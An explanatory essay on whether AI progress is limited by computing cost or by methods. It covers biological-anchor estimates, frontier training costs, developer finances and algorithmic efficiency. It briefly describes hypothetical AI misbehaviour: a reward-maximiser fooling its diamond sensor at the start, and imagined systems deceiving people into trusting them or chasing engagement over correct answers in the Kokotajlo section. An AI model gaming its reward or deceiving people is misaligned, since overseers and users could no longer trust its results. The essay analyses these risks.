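Even a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible is hard to specify. If the reward comes from a sensor that detects diamond, the best strategy may be to fool the sensor. To reward the actual amount of diamond in the world instead, a programmer would need a rule for finding diamond in AIXI's representation of the world. That representation is a huge collection of arbitrary programs, none of which has a part labelled "diamond", and the rule would have to work for all of them. AIXI also considers only computable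 worlds but isn't computable itself, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it. This makes it hard to say how AIXI would reason about damage or changes to its own machinery.

Defenders of the cost claim can reasonably reply that unlimited computing would also make it possible to predict text extremely well, since a machine can easily score predictions of the next word. A system that could predict what a skilled engineer would write next could do the engineer's work without anybody defining good engineering. It would copy the engineer's mistakes and need examples from people who can already do the job, but such a system may be enough if AI only has to match skilled humans. So with free computing, the missing method matters most for work that people can't already do well and work that has to be more dependable than theirs.

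### Replaying evolution with neurons

Finite estimates often start from the amount of computing that evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom measured this in neurons, because replaying evolution requires simulating each candidate's brain to find out how well it works. They assumed that 10^19 insects are alive at any time, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, since they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them before farming.

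Shulman and Bostrom then supposed that a computer has one year to run through a billion years of evolution:

FLOP/s needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude. A model that treats groups of neurons together might need two or three orders of magnitude less than the simplest neuron model.

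They give the resulting range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top agrees with their inputs, since their most detailed model needs about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their inputs imply. Their least demanding model needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s. They may have subtracted the last three orders of magnitude twice.

Their conclusion that a century of progress wouldn't be enough fits the corrected figure better than the printed one. They say that computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to improve by one order of magnitude, or about 15 orders in a century. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s, so a century of progress would reach almost exactly 10^31 but fall short of 10^34 by a factor of a thousand.

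The computer has to keep up these speeds for a whole year, which takes a total of between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

A cleverer search might save "5 or 10 or 25" orders of magnitude, which makes the range much wider. Taking 25 orders off the low total leaves 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single Nvidia chip of the kind in Denain and Wu's formula could do in about two minutes. In that case, cost stopped being the limit long ago, and we lack the knowledge of how to search. Taking only 5 orders off the high total leaves 4 × 10^46 FLOP, which nobody will ever be able to pay for. Whether the estimate supports the methods claim or the cost claim depends on a saving that nobody has measured.

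### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, reached nearly the same total as the low end of that range by counting worms. She assumed that about 10^21 very small animals, such as the worms known as nematodes, were alive at any time, and that each one's nervous system did about 10^4 FLOP/s. Animals with neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or very roughly 10^16 seconds. This gives:

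10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is her *evolution anchor*, which she gave a weight of 10%. The agreement with Shulman and Bostrom depends on using their neuron model that takes the least compute, so it is not reliable confirmation. With their simple model at 1,000 FLOP/s, their total would be 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

Cotra had reasons to think 10^41 was too high. Animal populations depended on food and space, not on how many candidates a search for intelligence needs. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in training. On her figures, evolution used that much every hundredth of a second, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first animals with neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) makes the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training outside researchers estimate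 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution.

The figure may also be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the earliest animals' DNA might take more computing than simulating their few neurons. Cotra left the estimate at 10^41 so that the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, and called this "an easy fudge".

### Bodies, surroundings and sunlight

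An estimate based on neurons includes the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that this leaves out most of what evolution computed. Counting brain activity makes sense for one person's lifetime, because the brain improves during that time. But evolution improves DNA, and an animal's heart or a change in the weather can affect how many descendants it leaves as much as its thoughts can.

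The essay therefore counts atoms. It assumes 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. It gives the total as 10^70 FLOP, but the inputs multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt also noticed. They add that one FLOP per atom per second is almost certainly too low, because every atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it.

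Much less detail may be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt use two examples from the writer Nuño Sempere. Hardware that can run the video game Minecraft does about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for the whole evolutionary period takes about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The same calculation for a computer that simulates Earth's atmosphere gives about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP. However, a single Minecraft world couldn't hold 10^21 worms, and if every worm needed its own world, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

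Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the least detailed world in which intelligence could still evolve, and stopped because they were making little progress. Simulating the surroundings might add almost nothing to the computing needed or multiply it by 10^19, and nobody can say which without knowing what the simulation has to contain. The uncertainty about cost therefore comes from an unanswered question of method.

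If evolution on Earth was lucky to produce intelligence, an estimate of the computing needed would also have to include failed attempts. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Ege Erdil put this correction at up to six orders of magnitude, but argued that none is needed if all the abilities that matter evolved within the last ten million years.

Erdil also proposed an estimate based on energy. He treated the Earth as a computer powered by sunlight, which supplies about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle, a physical law, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which limits how much computing each joule can support. After rough deductions for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that had nothing to do with evolution, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

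Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human brain, and then with that of a whole human body. They reasoned that a joule of sunlight must, on average, have powered less computing than a joule used by a person, so the result should still be an upper bound. The bound was about 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the body, slightly less than Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were roughly a thousand times lower.

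It is hard to see how Ahuja and Schmidt got such low numbers. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. They must have assumed a much slower brain, counted only a tiny part of the sunlight, or both. They call converting evolution into FLOP "very weird", and the energy approach doesn't seem to give a firmer number than counting worms does.

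Ahuja and Schmidt report that another critic, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would discard the biological estimates completely, because he thinks progress depends on new kinds of algorithm that nobody can predict from old ones. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who tries to use trends in the size of ships to predict when people will build spaceships. Carl Shulman replies that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing fairly soon after they have it, in which case computing is still the bottleneck. Yudkowsky expects the new algorithms to bring general AI sooner than the biological estimates suggest. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's report, also expects general AI to need a more efficient approach than today's, but thinks finding it could take much more than thirty years.

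### Brain-sized networks and slow feedback

Most of the weight in Cotra's report falls on cheaper estimates, which ask what it would take to train a network about as powerful as a brain without replaying evolution. She guessed that such a network would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The number of training examples it needs grows with the number of parameters. The cost of each example depends on what she calls the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The total is:

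training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

She considers, for instance, a small network that learns to play new video games as quickly as people do. She assumes 10^11 FLOP per second of experience and an hour of play per example, and her formula gives about 6 × 10^10 examples. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price for 2020. If one second of play were enough to judge an attempt, the same training would cost less than $60,000.

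Cotra's three estimates for a brain-sized network differ only in this horizon:

- *Short horizon*, with a typical length of about 32 seconds: 10^31 FLOP, with a weight of 20%.
- *Medium horizon*, about 9 hours: 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with a weight of 30%.
- *Long horizon*, about a year: 10^38 FLOP, with a weight of 15%.

These figures are from the report itself, and some summaries differ. Epoch AI's summary, for example, gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, and weights them differently, at 15% and 20%.

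The most demanding of the three needs ten million times as much computing as the least demanding, because it takes much longer to find out whether an attempt was any good. People who think the limit is a lack of methods point to the same problem. In Cotra's framework, slow feedback makes training more expensive but not impossible, so a better way of judging work early is worth as much as an enormous budget.

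Cotra suggests several ways to get faster feedback. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward steps that they expect to turn out well. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. According to Cotra, it won largely because its very strong fast-paced fighting made up for mediocre strategy across the whole game. The program was weakest at long-term strategy, where feedback is slowest, and that weakness would matter more in a job that depends mostly on long-term judgement.

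Cotra gives her *genome anchor*, 3 × 10^33 FLOP, a weight of 10%. It assumes a network that runs at the same speed but has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through short genomes that build large brains, rather than all possible large brains. She doubts that researchers could quickly design such a network. If it were easy, she argues, a network that learns new video games like a person would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and somebody would already have done it.

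### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) asks what people could build with existing methods and a trillion times more computing (an OOM is an order of magnitude). One of his imaginary systems, OmegaStar, is a game-playing AI the size of a human brain, with 10^34 FLOP available for training. He cites an estimate that a language model of that size would need only 10^30 FLOP to match people at predicting the next word. To use more of the available computing, he connects OmegaStar to a chatbot that billions of people can talk to, and makes maximising "user engagement" one of its games. Another system starts from an imaginary GPT-7, which has 10^17 parameters and learns from the whole world's library of video, audio and text.

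Anyone who believes that systems like these would amount to general AI has to accept that about 10^34 FLOP is enough, even without new ideas. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is then irrelevant. This helps readers test their own opinions, but it isn't evidence of what the systems would do.

In the discussion *How would something like OmegaStar be transformative?*, a reader objects that the mechanism is unclear. The reply is that OmegaStar and the system built on GPT-7 could plan and understand their own situation well enough to deceive people into trusting them. If that is right, a trillion times more computing would make systems capable but not dependable. The engagement game has a similar weakness, because a chatbot can keep people talking without giving correct answers.

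### One human lifetime

The smallest estimate is based on the computation one human brain does while a person grows up. Cotra puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s and allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a person to reach their most productive age, which gives a total of 10^24 FLOP.

She didn't think a transformative model would need so little computing, and raised the estimate about a thousandfold because existing models had needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have trained such a model already if those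 amounts were enough. These changes brought her *lifetime anchor* to about 10^28 FLOP, and she gave it a weight of only 5%.

GPT-4's training used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the unadjusted figure, yet GPT-4 still fell far short of general AI. Supporters of the methods claim can argue from this that if a child's brain learns to do what people do with a twentieth of the computing, a much better way of learning exists and developers haven't found it.

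A child doesn't start from nothing, because the genome passes on the results of a great deal of evolutionary search. But the genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and not all of that has to do with the brain, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge. It could easily contain a very good rule for learning, which is just the kind of method that people who see methods as the limit say is missing.

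This comparison also depends on how fast the brain computes. Ahuja and Schmidt quote published estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which would put a lifetime's computing between 10^21 and 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took more computing than a human lifetime only if the brain runs at less than about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

### The estimates in dollars

Denain and Wu's formula converts all of these amounts into money. At the same $2 an hour and 25% of peak speed as before, one dollar buys about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP. That is roughly four times as much as Cotra assumed for 2020, at a price she called optimistic. The last column of the table rounds annual world output, which is a little over $100 trillion, to $100 trillion.

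| Estimate | FLOP | Cost | Time for the world to produce that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | unlimited | unlimited | forever |
| Every atom involved in evolution | 10^60 | $2 × 10^42 | 2 × 10^28 years |
| Every neuron, most detailed model | 4 × 10^51 | $9 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^19 years |
| Every neuron, cheapest model | 3 × 10^41 | $7 × 10^23 | 7 billion years |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | $2 × 10^23 | 2 billion years |
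| Energy approach, human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | $4 × 10^22 | 400 million years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | $2 × 10^20 | 2 million years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | $7 × 10^16 | 700 years |
| OmegaStar's budget | 10^34 | $2 × 10^16 | 200 years |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | $7 × 10^15 | 70 years |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | $22 trillion | 12 weeks |
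| Lifetime anchor, adjusted | 10^28 | $22 billion | 2 hours |
| GPT-4's training, for comparison | 2.1 × 10^25 | $47 million | 15 seconds |
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | $2.2 million | under a second |

Karnofsky's figure of a million trillion dollars is far too low for the evolution anchor. At Cotra's 2020 price for computing, it would have bought 10^35 FLOP, which is much closer to her medium-horizon estimate.

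In her forecast, Cotra assumed that nobody would ever spend more than 1% of the largest country's output on a training run. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts this limit at about $200 billion for the United States. At the table's price, that would buy about 9 × 10^28 FLOP.

Replaying evolution would cost about a trillion times more than that. The essay reports that Cotra allowed for computing to become up to a million times cheaper and, for this anchor, for better methods to cut the requirement by up to 100,000 times. Even if both happened in full, the run would still cost $10 trillion. Cost certainly rules out a straightforward replay, and a bigger budget would do very little to change that. If general AI would otherwise need a search on the scale of evolution, progress depends mostly on finding ways to avoid it.

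The lifetime anchor, by contrast, has an adjusted price of $22 billion, which is well within the limit. If that estimate is right, cost is no longer the main obstacle, or soon won't be.

Cost is most plausibly the limit in the intermediate cases. A brain-sized network with a short horizon needs about a hundred times the computing that the $200 billion would buy, and cheaper chips and better algorithms could close that gap. With a medium horizon, it needs more than 300,000 times as much as the money would buy, a gap that is much harder to close. Cotra also assumes that developers already have suitable training data and environments. Even a developer with $22 trillion to spend would therefore have to find tasks that lead to general AI and in which half a minute of experience is enough to tell good work from bad.

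## What frontier training costs and who can pay

The largest training runs with public estimates have used 5% to 10% of the computing in Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor, which came to about $22 billion. These runs already cost little compared with the leading developers' total spending on computing.

### The bill for one run

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Denain and Wu's formula converts this into dollars. A chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, working at 25% of that speed, does about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. The run therefore needs about 560 million chip-hours, which cost $1.1 billion at $2 each. The cost ranges from $600 million under Denain and Wu's most favourable assumptions to $2.8 billion under their least favourable.

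The number of chip-hours also determines how big a cluster the developer needs to finish in a given time. The same run could use 260,000 chips for 90 days or 100,000 chips for nearly eight months.

Public information about GPT-4 suggests that 25% is a sensible guess. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data indicate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and the chip in the formula is about three times as good as an A100. To reach the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, the A100s must have averaged about 30% of their peak performance. But Denain and Wu's percentages are for pre-training, and a run with a lot of reinforcement learning may average a lower percentage.

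OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably a larger run. OpenAI called it its largest ever, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Live Trading News' *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, an article on a market blog, reports that Epoch AI's database put the run at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in October, which would cost $2.1 billion at the same rates. The actual cost may be quite different because OpenAI used newer hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying that Astra trained on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell-generation chips.

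Public figures for other closed models of 2026 are little better than guesses. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, for example, uses a figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which it says is "probably" that of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### What the final run leaves out

The cost of renting chips doesn't include pay for the people who design the training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. An earlier version of the paper attributes 15–22% of the cost to other server parts, 9–13% to the network connecting the servers, and only 2–6% to energy.

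Experiments add far more to the cost than the final training run. If Grok 4's final run took the same 9.6% share of research computing as OpenAI's did in 2024, the total cost of research computing for Grok 4 would have been nearly $12 billion.

AI companies also need computing power to serve their users. Live Trading News cites a Deloitte forecast that running models will take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for about nine training runs the size of Grok 4's.

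Training also takes up chips that developers need to serve users. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when he thought OpenAI had around 500,000. Such a run would probably have used around half of them for three months. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to answer requests and run experiments. So a developer that can easily pay for a run may still decide against it because it would lose too much business.

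Things other than price can limit a training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its research compute budget was projected to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time, and OpenAI probably didn't want to wait while competitors were pressing it. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it worked out how to scale those stages productively. On this account, OpenAI could afford a larger run but didn't yet have a good enough method for using the extra compute.

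### How fast the cost is rising

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Better chips account for most of the difference, because AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

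The older study by Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown more slowly, by 2.4 times a year since 2016. It measured *amortised* cost, which charges each run only for the share of the chips' useful life it uses. The earlier version predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Grok 4 has probably passed that already at rental prices, but rent includes the owner's profit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts amortised costs from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, and still puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, so the cost has roughly doubled every year.

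The starting point makes a big difference to these rates. Live Trading News compares Astra with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained two years earlier with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and gets growth of five times a year. But computing grew about 45-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or three times a year. Over four years, the first rate multiplies computing by 625 and the second by 81, so a forecast of when somebody will be able to afford general AI depends heavily on which rate continues.

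### What developers have promised to spend

Goldman Sachs projects about $7.6 trillion of capital spending on chips, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031. Most of this will not go to training one enormous model.

OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States have a planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, according to Live Trading News. Estimates of the price of a gigawatt vary widely. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who warned that the $8 trillion race for AGI might not be financially sustainable, put it at about $80 billion (Çıtak, 2025). Epoch AI gives $35 billion for the 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. At those prices, 9 gigawatts would cost between about $290 billion and $720 billion. Huang also says there are plans to bring 400,000 chips online, about four times the number that trained Astra.

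Anthropic has had to publish its commitments because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports the following figures from its amended filing of early November 2026:

- Spending commitments for computing came to $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.
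- Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second.
- The operating loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

The loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*). Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Four quarters at the third quarter's revenue would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due over the year, so Anthropic has to keep growing or raise more money to pay its other costs.

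Some of the promised spending may never happen. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. That is enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's every month, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

Investors fund this spending because they expect customers to pay for the results. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that the US AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return, according to The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, sees a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic because more businesses are choosing cheaper models that are good enough. In a survey of 200 companies, cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for more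 than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year earlier.

The budget for training depends partly on model quality. If customers have to check everything a model produces, they will pay less for it, and the developer will have less to spend on the next run. A shortage of money could then result from a lack of methods for quality. But a model that people can trust to work unsupervised could bring in enough revenue to pay for a much larger one.

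### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion run

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's research institute estimated that training general AI with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would take 7.8 million chips, four months, 26 gigawatts of power and $900 billion. It estimated that in the 2030s a suitable cluster might need $200 billion of computing and power equipment, and the training itself would cost about $20 billion. The Russian news agency Interfax reported these figures in *Deutsche Bank believes the best AI models will be "superintelligence" by 2030*.

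The $900 billion and $20 billion figures probably measure different things, so the cost of a run probably doesn't fall by the factor of 45 they imply. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 and 3,000 watts for each Rubin chip, including its share of the server. At those rates, 7.8 million chips would cost about $630 billion and draw 23 gigawatts, so the $900 billion seems to be the price of buying the chips, buildings and power equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, a four-month run uses a fifteenth of its life, which would put the run's cost at $60 billion. The bank's own assumption for the 2030s, that training costs a tenth of the cluster's price, would put it at $90 billion. A fall from either figure to $20 billion would make the run about three to five times cheaper.

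The press accounts don't include the number of FLOP the bank assumed, but it may have been about 2 × 10^29. Interfax also reports that about 6 gigawatts and $300–500 billion of computing infrastructure would be needed. According to Live Trading News, Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 report that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030 and would also need about 6 gigawatts. To finish such a run in four months, each of the 7.8 million chips would have to average about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is ten times the speed in the Grok 4 calculation, which seems plausible for chips two generations newer.

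If the bank did use Epoch AI's number, the $900 billion is the price of a training run the industry might manage by 2030, and there is no particular reason to think general AI needs exactly that much. On Cotra's scale, 2 × 10^29 FLOP is twenty times the adjusted lifetime anchor and one-fiftieth of the short-horizon estimate.

Press accounts also differ on what the bank expects. Interfax's headline says the best models will become superintelligent by 2030, meaning better than people in every field. United Daily News, in *True "superintelligence" may never be achieved*, reports that the bank's basic view is that it won't be achieved, because of fundamental limits on how fast AI systems can work. Interfax links the training costs to general AI, which the bank treats as an earlier stage. But both outlets describe general AI as matching people in certain areas or tasks, which is a much lower standard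 than the term normally implies, and some systems arguably meet it already. The estimate is a useful guide to the price of a very large training run, but it gives little reason to think that such a run would produce general AI.

### Power, memory and building time

A 26-gigawatt cluster would need as much power as about 24 sites like New Carlisle. Nobody could buy one today, even with $900 billion.

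Live Trading News explains how Epoch AI arrived at 6 gigawatts for the run in 2030. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed. Epoch AI then allowed for chips that are four times as efficient, for less precise arithmetic that doubles the work done per watt, and for a run that lasts three times as long:

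27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts, and a later version of the forecast gave a range of 4 to 16. Power was the tightest of the four constraints it examined. If chip supply had been the only limit, a training run could have used about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, more than four times what power allowed.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. If it is 2–6% of the bill, tripling its price would raise the total by just 4–12%, so developers can easily afford to outbid other users. Getting the power delivered quickly is harder. Live Trading News cites Berkeley Lab research showing that the median power project completed between 2018 and 2024 took more than four years from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation, but Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Developers can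 get around this delay to some extent by paying for gas turbines on their own sites instead of waiting for the grid.

Memory chips are harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (how fast they can move data in and out of memory) has grown 4.1-fold a year. This suggests that memory has kept up reasonably well so far, but it doesn't show how quickly factories could expand if developers wanted several times more.

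Physical shortages often look like high prices to the buyer. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but its customers wanted more than it had. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above the price of its long-term agreements. Paying more got Anthropic extra computing at short notice, but probably by outbidding someone else for chips that already existed.

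So the limit depends on the size of the run. For one like Grok 4's, neither money nor power is a serious obstacle to the largest developers. Musk's Colossus 2 data centre has capacity equal to 1.5 million of the chips in the formula, according to Epoch AI, and at 25% of peak it could do the run in about 16 days. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take the same site about 17 years, so the main constraint at that size is how fast companies can build and connect new sites. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Astra's level, it will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the beginning of 2030, or by the middle of 2031 if it grows threefold.

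Beyond that, money and power both run short. A training run of 10^31 FLOP, Cotra's short-horizon estimate, would cost $22 trillion at the earlier rates and need about 300 gigawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI assumed for 2030. A forecast in Live Trading News puts the demand of all the world's AI data centres that year at just over 100 gigawatts. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the gap, but a larger budget alone wouldn't close it soon.

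### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO* puts the total raised at $119.5 billion, including a private share sale alongside the public one. The next day the shares fell about 9% and the Nasdaq index fell 5.3%. Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* reports double-digit falls for the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

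The fall in Anthropic's share price didn't take away the money it had just raised. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gives the price that day as $87.28, still above the $83 that the first buyers paid. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together with the $119.5 billion from the share sale, that is more than three times what its computing commitments require over the following year, even if some of the sale money went to its founders.

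Companies that still have to raise money are in a weaker position. Analysts and investors told Weinberg that OpenAI and smaller developers may find it harder to sell shares, and that established companies may struggle to raise debt or equity for expansion. They made these predictions within days of the fall, and there is little evidence yet of cancelled loans or abandoned sites. According to an undated headline in The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $4.19 billion in Canadian bonds, but this may have been before the shares fell.

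Debt matters more here than share prices, because so much of the construction depends on it. IEEE ComSoc, citing Bank of America, reports that the large cloud companies borrowed more than $300 billion in 2026, up from $136 billion the year before. The trade publication Forkast reports that separate companies, set up to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, have borrowed $71 billion to do so. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' resale value, so lenders rely on its credit more than on Anthropic's.

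Anthropic says in its filing that it could lose some of the computing it has contracted for if its partners can't raise the money for chips. A developer with plenty of cash may then have to delay a training run because lenders no longer trust the company that was going to buy the hardware. Olson points out that the established cloud companies are safer because they have profitable businesses outside AI and can afford to wait.

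## How much progress came from spending and how much from better methods

Developers have spent more on training every year, but they have also learned to get the same performance from less computation. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

### Counting better methods as extra compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures better methods in effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would need to get the same result. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 10^23, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

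Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives growth rates based on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 10.7-fold (the factors are rounded). Over five years, training compute grows about 600-fold and efficiency about 240-fold, which raises effective compute roughly 140,000-fold.

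On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, compute accounts for 54% of this growth and better methods for 46%. Compute's share rises to 59% if compute grew fivefold a year, the faster rate that Epoch AI reports for leading language models. Spending accounts for only part of compute's share, because chips also became cheaper and developers ran them for longer.

### The first measurements

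In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown trained six image classifiers, published between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. The comparison is well controlled because they trained the models themselves, but it covers only one task, which was easy by 2019.

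In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. They then let each parameter and each word count for more in later years, and fitted the yearly increase to the data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3).

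By extrapolation, better methods produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Its estimated share is larger, between 60% and 95%, when measured by how much each factor reduced the models' errors.

No comparison in the data showed a gain close to 22,000-fold. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Epoch AI also reports that Parker Whitfill criticized the model for assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without this assumption, the estimated growth could be as much as nine times slower.

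### Sixfold or sixtyfold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores instead of prediction error to measure progress. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

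Measuring how much of the rise in capability came from better methods requires knowing how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. One study estimated this from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series. Its main result was a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times depending on the model family.

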